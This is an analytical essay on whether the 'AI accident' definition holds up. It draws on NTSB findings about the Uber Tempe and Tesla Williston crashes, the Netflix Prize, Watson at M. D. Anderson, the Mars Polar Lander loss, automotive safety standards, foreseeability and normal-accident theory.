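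The board attributed the contributing factors that concern Uber to its safety culture, but did not name safety culture as the cause of the crash. The paper's mistake is understandable, because the abstract of the board's report describes safety culture as a focus of the investigation, and the board found that it created conditions that contributed to the operator's distraction. The organisational failings are still prominent in the board's findings, but someone who knew the crash only from the paper would not learn that the board put the operator's role ahead of them.

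Raji and Dobbe also make the broader claim that investigators attributed both crashes primarily to people's lack of engagement with a safety feature, not to how the feature worked. For Tempe, this is closer to the official wording but still oversimplifies it. The board separately found that Uber had increased the risk by ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. These are faults in how safety features worked or in which ones were active. Engineers could have corrected them without changing anyone's attitude, and Uber's engineers did so after the crash.

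### Autopilot near Williston

The other crash happened on 7 May 2016 near Williston, Florida. A truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. He had been using Autopilot, Tesla's system for adjusting a car's speed to the traffic ahead and steering within a lane. Raji and Dobbe include the crash under safe exploration because, although Tesla had sold the car as a finished product, it also collected data from customers' cars to train new models.

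Raji and Dobbe write that press reports focused on the system's failure to tell the white side of the truck from the sky. Tesla's statement, which Dobbe quotes, also said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. Both accounts suggest that the car was meant to detect crossing trucks and missed one.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives a different account. Tesla had designed its collision warning and emergency braking to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, asked a dozen manufacturers, none claimed that its emergency braking in models up to 2016 would stop for crossing traffic. The regulator also tested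 a Tesla and a comparable car, found that neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path, and concluded that the Tesla had no defect.

Raji and Dobbe write that the car could not "recognize the impending crash", words they took from the NTSB's press release. The full sentence appears in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, and the half they left out describes a system that "was not designed to, and could not" identify the truck. Including it would have strengthened their case, since it is hard to blame a malfunction when the manufacturer never built the car to do the task.

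Raji and Dobbe relate the Tesla crash to "safe interruptibility", the technical problem of building a system that people can reliably stop. The Tesla met that requirement, since its driver could have braked at any moment. He and the truck driver had a clear line of sight and up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. But the car's records show no braking or steering before the crash, and the driver's last input was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph almost two minutes earlier.

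Raji and Dobbe attribute this to his relying too much on the automation and not understanding its limits. They describe him as "bewildered and terrified" once the danger was close. The NTSB instead describes "inattention" and a "lack of reaction to the presence of the truck", which fits a man who never looked up at least as well as one who froze.

The records do support the claim of overreliance. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in that time. Above 45 mph, it allowed one to five minutes of hands-off driving before it showed a warning. It showed seven warnings on this trip and followed six of them with a chime, and each time a touch of the wheel reset it. According to Tesla's manual, automatic steering was for highways with entry and exit ramps, and for a fully attentive driver, but the software did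 not enforce this. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, and Autopilot would have let the driver drive at 90 mph there.

The official probable cause was "the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way", combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance because it "permitted his prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and let him use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. Raji and Dobbe do not list the truck driver, whom the police cited for failing to yield, as a cause of the crash.

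Still, Raji and Dobbe are right that the board cared about safeguards. In the press release reprinted by the Center for Auto Safety, Robert Sumwalt, who led the NTSB, blamed the death on human error combined with "the lack of sufficient system safeguards". Tesla's response included new safeguards. An update four months after the crash shortened the time a driver could keep his hands off the wheel without a warning, and disabled automatic steering for up to an hour after three warnings.

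### Products that people expect to fail

Raji and Dobbe's most important argument about accidents is that the products in both crashes were in effect undergoing public testing and "were *expected* to fail." If so, the software's mistake explains little, because everyone developing it knew that it would make mistakes. The missing safeguards explain why a mistake killed someone in each case.

The NTSB reasoned in much the same way about Uber. It found that the system was still in development, "with associated limitations and expectations of failure", and that the danger from those limitations depended on the extra layers of protection around it. One limitation was that the software had no provision for jaywalkers, and Uber could hardly claim ignorance of it. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away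 from crosswalks. Its training course even used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for such people. Uber then failed to make sure that the operators were watching the road.

The argument is weaker for the Tesla, a car on general sale. Its engineers knew that the emergency braking did not cover crossing traffic, but the NTSB observed that the public may not understand the limits of partial automation even though the designers do. So the engineers expected the system to fail in some situations, but the driver who died using a feature called Autopilot quite possibly did not. This arguably makes the missing safeguards matter more, because the driver was the final safeguard and may not have known how often he would need to intervene.

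Both crashes count against the condition that an accident must be unanticipated, if that condition applies to kinds of event rather than particular events. The companies knew in advance about the gap in what their software could handle, even if nobody predicted that a particular woman would cross a particular road. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accepted the condition and concluded that the Tempe crash "was not an accident". In a statement attached to the "Accident Report" on the crash, he argued that accidents are unforeseeable, whereas this one was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

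The software's mistakes still matter. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Better software would have saved her, as would an attentive operator, and Volvo's brakes probably would have too. The case for putting safeguards first is that a company running a test can't know which mistakes its software will make, since the test is meant to find them. But it does know there will be some, and it can keep a second person in the car.

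### The Netflix Prize

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is *Doe v. Netflix*, a class action over the Netflix Prize, a contest to make the company's film recommendations more accurate. Subscribers objected that the contest exposed their private records. According to Raji and Dobbe, they had a legal remedy only because American law gives unusually strong protection to records of what people watch. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without that law, given how much it gained from better recommendations. They compare this with young people's addiction to screens, where companies face less legal risk and, in their view, have not meaningfully changed course.

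Amodei and colleagues' idea of a side effect explains part of this. The contest rewarded accuracy and didn't include privacy, just as the robot's reward didn't include the vase. But the robot broke the vase because of what it had learned to do, whereas the privacy problem came from a decision by people at Netflix to hold the contest. The problem would have been the same if every entry had been useless, so it didn't involve an AI system departing from what it was meant to do.

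Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may already know about a harm and prefer the benefit, whereas an engineer who forgets to account for a vase would usually be glad to hear about it. A better reward function would not remedy this, because the people who control a system choose what it is for, and Raji and Dobbe write that they sometimes do so "in knowing direct opposition" to the well-being of people with less influence.

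It is less clear whether Netflix knowingly made a trade-off. Raji and Dobbe cite 2006 research on how to break the anonymity of the contest's data, published three years before the press coverage they cite of the lawsuit. That research made the danger public knowledge, so the case looks more like a knowing trade-off the longer the data stayed in use. But Raji and Dobbe offer no evidence of what Netflix expected when it first released the data, and if the company wrongly believed the data were anonymous, the release was a mistake rather than a trade-off.

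They then extend the idea of a side effect to harms that come from building AI systems. Developers of facial recognition need millions of faces, which they can't usually get without intruding on people's privacy. Companies pay workers poorly to label data, some of it graphic. Training large models uses energy and so contributes to climate change. These harms are real, but if the energy used by a model that works as intended counts as a safety failure, "safety" covers more or less everything that is wrong with the AI industry, and the term doesn't help an engineer who wants to know why a car hit someone.

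### Watson at M. D. Anderson

The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool built on IBM's Watson that was supposed to recommend cancer treatments. Raji and Dobbe report that an internal investigation found the tool fell short of medicine's "gold standard". Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the tool drew on official guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to be useful in the clinic.

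Raji and Dobbe present this as a problem of scalable oversight, and the term explains a good deal. The true objective was better treatment for real patients, but the developers could not observe that, so they used the published literature as a substitute. They think the term misses that the developers could have recognised beforehand that the problem was a poor match for machine learning. IBM's genomics project was a better match, because genetic data are structured and consistently recorded, and machine learning is good at finding patterns in such data. Raji and Dobbe call that project the most successful Watson launch up to then.

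They also give an example of the tool's rigidity. In 2018, American regulators approved a drug for any tumour with a certain genetic mutation, after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but a system that learns from large numbers of cases would not change its predictions because of four. This is a fair point about machine learning, but the episode can't have helped to close the project in Houston. Raji and Dobbe write that the programme closed "as a result", yet the sources they cite for the investigation and the closure date from 2016 and 2017, before the drug's approval.

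It is also unclear whether the tool harmed any patients. Raji and Dobbe write that it put patients at risk of worse care, but then that no physician ever trusted it enough to use it on actual patients. If the second statement is right, the hospital lost a great deal of money, but no patient got worse care because of the tool. One could even count this as a success for human oversight. Unlike the driver near Williston, who trusted his system and didn't watch the road, the doctors in Houston doubted theirs and did not use it.

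### What four cases can support

Raji and Dobbe offer three themes for discussion, one of which is that safety research should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory. Practice here includes specifying, building, testing, integrating and maintaining a system. The Tempe crash supports this point better than they show. Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency brakes because of a problem in fitting two systems together. After the crash, its engineers had time and a reason to look for a solution, which no theory of reward functions would have found. They changed the frequency of Uber's radars and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

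Raji and Dobbe also want researchers to test their ideas of what goes wrong against real cases instead of relying on speculation. This is good advice, but real cases are a useful test only if researchers take care to describe them accurately. Raji and Dobbe read two official reports, yet they misstated the cause of one crash, left out the truck driver's part in the other, and cut the most telling words from a quotation.

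Raji and Dobbe picked four cases because they fitted three descriptions, so the cases can show that the technical vocabulary is missing something but not how often that matters. They close by saying that reports hardly ever blame a technological malfunction, which is a large generalisation from four cases, particularly when two are car crashes investigated by the same agency. They also did not include a case in which the technical explanation was enough, which would have shown where such explanations stop being useful.

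Amodei and colleagues could add that they were choosing research problems for machine learning, not trying to explain disasters. A list of engine faults can be correct even though drunk driving also causes crashes. But this defence works only if people remember that limited aim. If they take the list as an account of what AI safety is, they will leave out the supervision of test drivers.

### Whose intentions should count?

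The remaining theme bears most directly on the definition. Raji and Dobbe write that anyone considering an accident should look at its effects on everyone concerned, not only at "alignment with technical design intent". They argue that a small group of developers and entrepreneurs should not decide what counts as safe in a hospital or on a public road.

Two of Raji and Dobbe's four cases arguably aren't accidents, so the definition seems right to exclude them. Netflix appears to have accepted a loss of privacy for other people, at least in the end, and the Watson tool apparently hurt nobody. For Netflix, though, Raji and Dobbe object to the exclusion itself. They ask for an analysis that goes beyond "an assumption of benevolent designer intent". Measuring harm by its distance from the designer's wishes makes sense if the designer wishes everyone well. But if the designer is content for strangers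 to be harmed, a system that harms them hasn't departed from what it was meant to do, so the definition counts fewer accidents the more callous the designer is.

This reply shows that a field which studies only departures from the designers' wishes will ignore people whom designers knowingly harm, but it doesn't show that those harms should be called accidents. A factory owner who pours waste into a river to save money has not had an accident, and calling it one would understate his responsibility. The more sensible conclusion is that preventing accidents is only part of making AI safe. Raji and Dobbe don't clearly choose between this and the stronger claim that the meaning of "accident" should change.

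The crashes count as accidents whether we judge them by what the designers wanted or by what everyone else wanted. Nobody, including Uber's engineers, wanted the car to kill a pedestrian. Designer intent therefore gives the right verdict here, though it explains little about how the crash happened. Only a case like Netflix's, in which the designers and the people affected want different things, can show that designer intent is the wrong standard.

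The definition is harder to replace than to reject, because the people affected by a system rarely agree among themselves. Some Netflix subscribers presumably valued better recommendations more than they feared exposure. If a system failed whenever it went against anyone's wishes, almost every system would be failing all the time. Raji and Dobbe propose "broad deliberation", with real opportunities for affected communities to object, but they don't say how it would settle a disagreement.

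Pennsylvania is a modest example of someone other than the designer setting the standard. Four months after the Tempe crash, the state published guidance asking companies that test automated cars on its roads above 25 mph to put a second person in the front seat or give a lone operator enhanced training. Officials told the NTSB that Uber's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced the guidance. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained one. A company that sends out a lone operator without enhanced training at 45 mph now falls short of a public standard, whatever its designers intended. When the NTSB finished its report, another company could still have tested its cars in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

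## Can a system cause an accident while doing what it was designed to do?

A computer at a chemical plant in England controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and the flow of water to a condenser that cooled the reaction. Its programmers had instructions to make it sound an alarm and leave every control where it was if anything in the plant went wrong. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the controls alone. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

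In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson uses this case to show that an accident can happen without any component failing. The low oil did not heat the reactor, and the computer followed its rule exactly. The case is hard to fit into a definition that requires every accident to involve a departure from what the designers wanted.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson defines a component's reliability as the probability that it will behave as specified, over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench but cannot show there that the valve is safe, because safety depends on what the valve is connected to and when it opens.

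High reliability is therefore not enough to make a system safe. A more reliable computer would have kept the cooling water low more dependably, and a second computer with the same instructions would have done the same. Backup systems can also cause problems. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control system, every software problem came from the extra code that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

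High reliability isn't necessary for safety either. Suppose a railway signal shows red whenever its current drops, and a loose wire makes the current drop several times a week. The signal is very unreliable and passengers are often late, but the fault never causes a collision.

Even stopping is safe only in the right surroundings. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a driverless taxi may stop when it can't handle a situation safely. This can prevent a crash, but it can also delay a fire engine. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work in some way, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents had hurt someone, but delaying an ambulance endangers the patient even if they survive.

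Reliability still matters, since a car with unreliable brakes is dangerous. The claim is that a system can be reliable or safe without being both, so evidence of one isn't enough to establish the other. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise two well-known schools of accident research for confusing safety with reliability.

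In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) finds the same confusion in AI safety. He criticizes the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments, for grouping reliability problems, bias and loss of control together as "risks from malfunctions". He agrees that unreliable models are a serious problem, as current methods can't reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. But a model that answered every question as its developers specified could still do harm if a hospital used it for the wrong job.

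### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. As planned, it turned to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth. It was due to land about twelve minutes later, but nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the loss to a signal that probably lasted a few hundredths of a second.

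Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software would shut them down as soon as any leg signalled contact. To guard against a stray reading, the software counted a contact only if the same sensor signalled it in two consecutive readings, 10 milliseconds apart.

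The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In tests, the jolt made the sensors signal a touchdown for between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always cover two readings, a signal of less than 10 never would, and a signal in between might. Once the software had two readings, it stored the result and kept it after the signal stopped.

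At 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensor readings. It first checked for broken sensors by rejecting any that already indicated contact. But the jolt had happened about a minute earlier, so the sensors now correctly indicated no contact.

| Moment | Sensor's reading | Result stored in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Legs unfold at 1,500 metres | contact, briefly | touchdown |
| Descent to 40 metres | no contact | touchdown |
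| Check for broken sensors at 40 metres | no contact, so the sensor passes | touchdown |
| Immediately afterwards | no contact | touchdown, from a working sensor: engines off |

The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second when this happened. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after another 40 metres its speed would have been √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 22 metres per second. The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second.

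The check would have caught a sensor that was stuck on. When engineers tested that case, the software rejected the bad sensor and landed using the others. A working sensor that had reacted to a jolt was therefore more dangerous to the lander than one that was stuck on.

### What the investigators knew

The board had to reconstruct the final descent without flight data to confirm any explanation, because the project had decided to save money by not transmitting data during the descent. The board considered 33 possible failures and judged seven plausible, including steep ground, loss of control and a micrometeoroid strike on the heat shield. It called premature engine shutdown the most probable cause and thought there was "little doubt" about it.

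Tests had shown that the legs produced false signals and that the software would keep them. Spaceflight Now reported that on a similar lander NASA was preparing for 2001, the sensors tripped in four of five tests when the legs unfolded. JPL's board considered it almost certain that at least one of the three legs had sent a false signal long enough for the software to accept. The board could not know whether the lander was still working when the final descent began, but if it was, the engines almost certainly stopped too early. That makes this explanation much stronger than the other six, which all depended on something that may not have gone wrong.

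Leveson writes that the lander's components met their requirements and "operated exactly the way the designers had planned", but JPL's board writes that the software was "not properly implemented". The descriptions conflict because two sets of requirements applied to the lander.

The requirements for the whole system called for the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor's load steady. They also barred the software from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the ground, a height later changed to 40. The separate requirements document for the software left out the instruction about when to start using the readings. The programmers met the requirements in that document, and tests based on it could not reveal the omission. Even the original instruction didn't mention that unfolding the legs would set off the sensors.

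Leveson's description is therefore accurate for the software document but too strong for the whole project, because the project's systems engineers had planned to keep early readings from affecting the landing. She allows for this in the same passage, where she attributes such losses to errors in assigning a system's functions to its components.

The engineers came close to finding the problem before launch. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors gave no signal because of a mistake in a wiring drawing. After fixing the wiring, they pushed up on the feet and confirmed that the software registered a touchdown, but they did not repeat the unfolding test. An engineer discovered the problem only after the loss, while testing the 2001 lander. The engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised that the engines still shut down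 prematurely.

### Cars without a malfunction

Car industry safety standards distinguish between a broken system and a badly conceived one. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Koopman and Widen report that it defines malfunctioning behaviour as a "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent", where an "item" may be a whole car. They observe that this approach rests implicitly on the assumption that a car will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. Defining an AI accident as a departure from what the system was meant to do rests on much the same assumption.

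A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It applies when a car is dangerous even though nothing has malfunctioned, because its specification is incomplete or its technology isn't good enough. For example, a camera that can't see through fog may be in working order. The standard also covers a car's inability to prevent or cope with reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to be driving itself. Both problems were present when a Tesla drove under a truck near Williston, with brakes that its makers hadn't designed for crossing traffic.

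Such a weakness may do no harm until a particular situation triggers it. Koopman and Widen describe a driverless taxi that was following a long bus with a joint in the middle. The taxi's software tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half, and drove into it. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations into four groups according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples in this grid are illustrations, not the standard's own:

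| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Following a car on a dry, straight road | A truck crossing the road, if the engineers know the brakes won't respond |
| **Unknown** | An odd junction that nobody tested but the car handles well | A jointed bus, before anyone discovers that the software ignores half of it |

Developers search for unknown unsafe situations by testing and driving the car. Once they find one, they can improve the car or restrict where it operates. They continue until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable. The risk from unknown situations is harder to judge because nobody can list the ones that testing hasn't found.

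Sometimes the intended behaviour is the hazard. Koopman and Widen cite an American recall of a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal. The recall was for a safety defect, even though a car that did this was working as programmed, so the standard for a defect can't have been what the programmers intended.

### When a miss is within the specification

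Machine learning makes it harder to separate malfunctions from other faults, because nobody writes the rule a trained system uses to recognise a pedestrian. Suppose a carmaker requires a detector to find pedestrians in at least 99.9% of encounters, and the finished detector finds them in 99.95%. It will miss about five in 10,000 encounters, while the requirement allowed ten. Each miss could kill someone, even though the detector meets its specification and an engineer who examines it may find nothing to repair.

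ISO first dealt with this subject in an annex to ISO 21448, which includes a section on the "implications for machine learning", according to Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023). In December 2024, ISO published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers undesired behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a car's AI components. The five missed pedestrians would be output insufficiencies, while a damaged chip would be a hardware error. UL, which tests and certifies products for safety, says the document extends both older standards and covers poor performance as well as malfunctions.

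The document concentrates on machine learning in general, without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that a car's AI poses no unreasonable risk, and ISO's draft had sections on data, system architecture, and the choice of measurements and thresholds. This seems a sensible place to look for the detector's problem, because the important decision was to accept 99.9%. The document is a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full international standard, and by February 2026 ISO had already marked it for revision.

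### Harm as normal operation

People who worry about advanced AI have a similar objection to the phrase "AI accident". The phrase suggests a single event that interrupts a system's normal work, but they are concerned about systems whose normal work is destructive. For example, a paperclip maximiser that dismantles a city for its metal is doing what its objective specifies, and it would destroy more of the city if it worked better.

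The strongest version of the objection is that any specification people know how to write would end badly if a sufficiently advanced AI carried it out fully. This prediction concerns systems far more capable than the reactor computer or a driverless taxi, and neither the reactor case nor the lander case can confirm it. Those two cases show that a system can cause a disaster by following an ordinary-looking rule, but each rule did damage only in particular circumstances. The reactor's computer, for example, would have handled most gearbox warnings without incident.

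A system can cause harm by succeeding even if it is not superintelligent. Koopman and Widen point out that travelling by car is far more dangerous than travelling by public transport. If driverless taxis were as safe as human drivers and drew passengers away from trains, more people could die. The additional deaths would happen in crashes that most people would call accidents. But an investigator who studied the crashes one at a time would not discover why there were more of them, because the increase would come from the service attracting passengers, as intended.

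Defenders of the phrase can reply that the 2016 definition never assumed a system without bugs is harmless. Amodei and colleagues included poor design, and their first example of it is the wrong objective function. This answers the charge against the definition, but not the complaint about how the word sounds. When the International AI Safety Report puts loss of control under "malfunctions", a reader may well picture a broken machine that someone can mend.

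### What the best defence costs

The best defence of the departure condition is that all of these systems departed from what their designers wanted. The owners of the chemical plant wanted the chemicals to stay in the reactor. If asked beforehand about a gearbox warning just after the catalyst went in, they would surely have said to keep increasing the water. JPL's board wrote that the lander's software "did not behave in the manner intended". On this view, Leveson's cases show only that written specifications are incomplete, so departures should be measured against the intended specification.

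The defence succeeds in each of these cases, but it would succeed in almost any other case too, because it counts every unwanted result as a departure. Hardly any designer wants a loss, so nearly every loss is a departure from what the designer wanted. When a cook cuts a finger with a kitchen knife, for example, the knife's maker wanted the knife to be sharp but did not want anyone to bleed. If the intended specification includes "cuts no fingers", the knife departed from it, even though it cut the finger in the same way it cuts food.

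The condition still excludes harms that designers wanted or were willing to accept, but this depends on the designers' attitudes and no longer on how the system behaved. A reactor with a jammed water valve, a reactor whose computer obeyed a bad rule, and a detector that misses a pedestrian while exceeding its required accuracy all count as departures.

Comparing a system with the behaviour its designers approved, rather than the results they hoped for, would make the condition stricter but would misclassify real events. The jammed valve would count as a departure, but the computer that followed its instructions would not. If a car rolled through a stop sign as programmed and hit a cyclist, the crash wouldn't count as an accident, because someone had approved the rolling. One could reply that nobody approved rolling through that sign with a cyclist in the way. But nobody would have approved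 any other crash either, so this reply brings back the version that covers every unwanted result.

The car industry kept the meaning of "malfunction" narrow and wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that occur without a malfunction. The standards therefore cover both kinds of hazard, and an engineer can still tell whether to replace a sensor or rewrite a requirement. If "departure" is stretched to cover both kinds, a crash counts as an accident in either case, but the engineer can't tell from the word which repair to make.

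## Must an accident be unforeseen?

The definition's remaining condition is that the people responsible did not foresee what happened. Suppose a company runs 50,000 driverless cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year, and its records show one fatal crash per 50 million miles. The fleet drives 500 million miles a year, so the company should expect ten fatal crashes a year.

The actual number will vary. The Poisson model is a standard way to estimate by how much, and it assumes that crashes happen independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is e^(−λ) × λ^k / *k*!, where e is about 2.718. With λ = 10, the chance of a year without any fatal crashes is e^(−10), or about 0.005%, and the chance of between 5 and 15 crashes is about 92%.

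Any single car has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of a fatal crash that year, so nobody can say in January which cars will be involved. But the company can calculate in advance that it should expect about ten fatal crashes in total. These same crashes are accidents if "unanticipated" applies to particular events, but not if it applies to kinds of event.

The model's assumption that crashes are independent is doubtful, because the cars share software and one fault can affect them all. Suppose the company has just installed new software and thinks the fleet is equally likely to average 2 or 18 fatal crashes a year. The expected number is still ten, but the chance of a year with no fatal crashes rises to about 7%. The company can't predict precisely how many people will die, but it can be 93% sure that someone will.

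### Foreseen by whom, and when

The definition also doesn't specify whose foresight counts. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some people in the many separate teams at NASA and its contractors knew about this danger. Whether NASA foresaw the explosion depends on whether an organisation knows what some of its staff know.

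Knowledge can also stay inside a company. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX and argued to regulators that its record in a military tanker was evidence enough. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. They could not have foreseen a failure that depended on those differences, but people at Boeing were much better placed to foresee it.

Another of Kroll and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to say what counts as a "kind" of event. Developers built a model to find patients who needed extra care, using past healthcare spending to measure how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would hide it. They had foreseen this kind of harm if the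 kind is "bias", but not if it is "bias from using spending to measure illness".

Anyone can predict that something will go wrong, so every harm counts as foreseen if it is described broadly enough. A sensible limit is that the kind of harm predicted must be narrow enough for somebody to know what to change. For example, somebody could act on a warning that medical spending understates how ill Black patients are, but hardly on a warning that the model may be biased.

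Foresight also has to come in time, presumably while somebody could still prevent the harm. An engineer who first notices the vase when the robot is an inch away has foreseen the breakage, but too late to stop it.

### Merton and "unintended consequences"

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the idea its best-known name in a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He wanted to explain why organised action, which usually has an explicit purpose and procedure, produces results that nobody foresaw. He later used "unintended" as if it meant "unanticipated", and most social scientists followed him.

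Treating "unintended" as if it meant "unanticipated" hides the harms that people foresee, don't want, and accept anyway. The Chinese government introduced its one-child policy to slow population growth, and under that policy families' preference for sons led to a shortage of girls. Social scientists often call the shortage an unintended consequence, which is true but suggests that nobody foresaw it. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, officials anticipated the shortage, went ahead with the policy, and suppressed research on the shortage.

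People in charge can benefit from the assumption that they didn't foresee a bad outcome. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied how American presidents took their country into the Vietnam War, found that specialists had told them in detail what to expect. He rejected the popular picture of leaders who stumbled into a quagmire one small step at a time. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on technology design, similarly argues that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

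Including "unanticipated" in a definition at least makes surprise an explicit requirement, but excluding harms that people foresaw and accepted still needs a defence.

### The case for requiring surprise

Some accident researchers define an accident as an unexpected event with an undesirable outcome. The definition needs both parts because neither an unpleasant event that everyone expected nor a pleasant surprise is an accident.

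Ordinary usage gives some support to the view that an accident must be unforeseen. When a firm demolishes a building, dust settles on the neighbours' windows. The firm doesn't intend this, but nobody calls it an accident, because the firm expected the dust and may already have booked a window cleaner. The engineer who saw the cheap vase and ran the robot anyway is in the same position. A definition that required only "unintended" harm would count both the dust and the broken vase as accidents, so it seems too broad.

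There is also a moral argument that calling a harm an accident understates the responsibility of someone who expected it and went ahead, like the factory owner in the earlier example who pours waste into a river.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, describes accidents as unforeseen. It says they occur when systems fail "in ways their designers never anticipated", although the developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. Its example is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which it says crashed because of a single missing hyphen. The survey also criticises the "move fast and break things" style of development for conflicting with the testing needed to prevent accidents, and recommends staged deployment and safety testing. But a developer who skips such tests isn't following reasonable safety practices, so the resulting harm would not be an accident under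 the survey's description, even though it is the kind of harm the survey's advice should prevent.

The demolition firm knows before it starts that its dust will dirty these particular windows. The car company knows that some of its cars will kill people, but for any particular car the odds are 5,000 to 1 against. One can therefore say that the company chose to accept about ten deaths a year and also that each crash is an accident. The choice was to run the fleet, which may even be a good decision if human drivers would have killed twenty people over the same distance, while the accident is what happened on a particular road. The argument from cost and choice rules out calling a particular event an accident if somebody confidently expected it and could have prevented it, but it doesn't rule out accidents of a kind that somebody expected.

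### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the best-known argument that individual disasters can be surprising even when disasters of that kind are predictable. Perrow wrote it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and his theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts interact in ways that operators can't observe directly. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the operators' confusion. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into a large one. He called such an accident "normal" because it results from the way the system is built, even if it is rare.

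Maas (2018) applies the theory to AI in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* and predicts accidents that are "'unforeseeable' yet inevitable". Systems that learn from data are hard to understand, and developers can't test them against every situation they will meet. In financial trading or cyber defence, they also act too quickly for a person to intervene. Extra safety features can create new problems, as they did on NASA's experimental aircraft. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft can learn from near misses, but with some AI systems it may be unclear what would count as a near miss.

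Maas exempts some uses, such as a biased program that advises on prison sentences. The program does harm, but courts act on its advice slowly, so people have time to find errors. Maas argues by analogy, showing that many AI systems share the features that worried Perrow, but doesn't measure how often they fail.

Other researchers doubted that such accidents are inevitable. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied how some organisations avoid accidents while running dangerous technology (Dietterich, 2018, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*). Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, list what these organisations have in common, including constant training, backup systems, and a culture that lets staff on the spot make decisions while keeping everyone committed to safety.

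They also report that Shrivastava and colleagues, in trying to reconcile the two schools, remarked that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each year. It would certainly have one if it ran forever, but the chance over a working life of 30 years is about 0.3%. The fleet of driverless cars, at its recorded rate, has a chance above 99.99% of a fatal crash within a year. Both accidents are "inevitable", so anyone who claims to have foreseen an accident because the system was complex still needs to say how likely it was, and how soon.

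The likelihood of an accident can change, too. In Shrivastava and colleagues' account, a good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually abandon written procedures for quicker ones. This may cause no trouble for years, until people can't work together as closely as an emergency requires.

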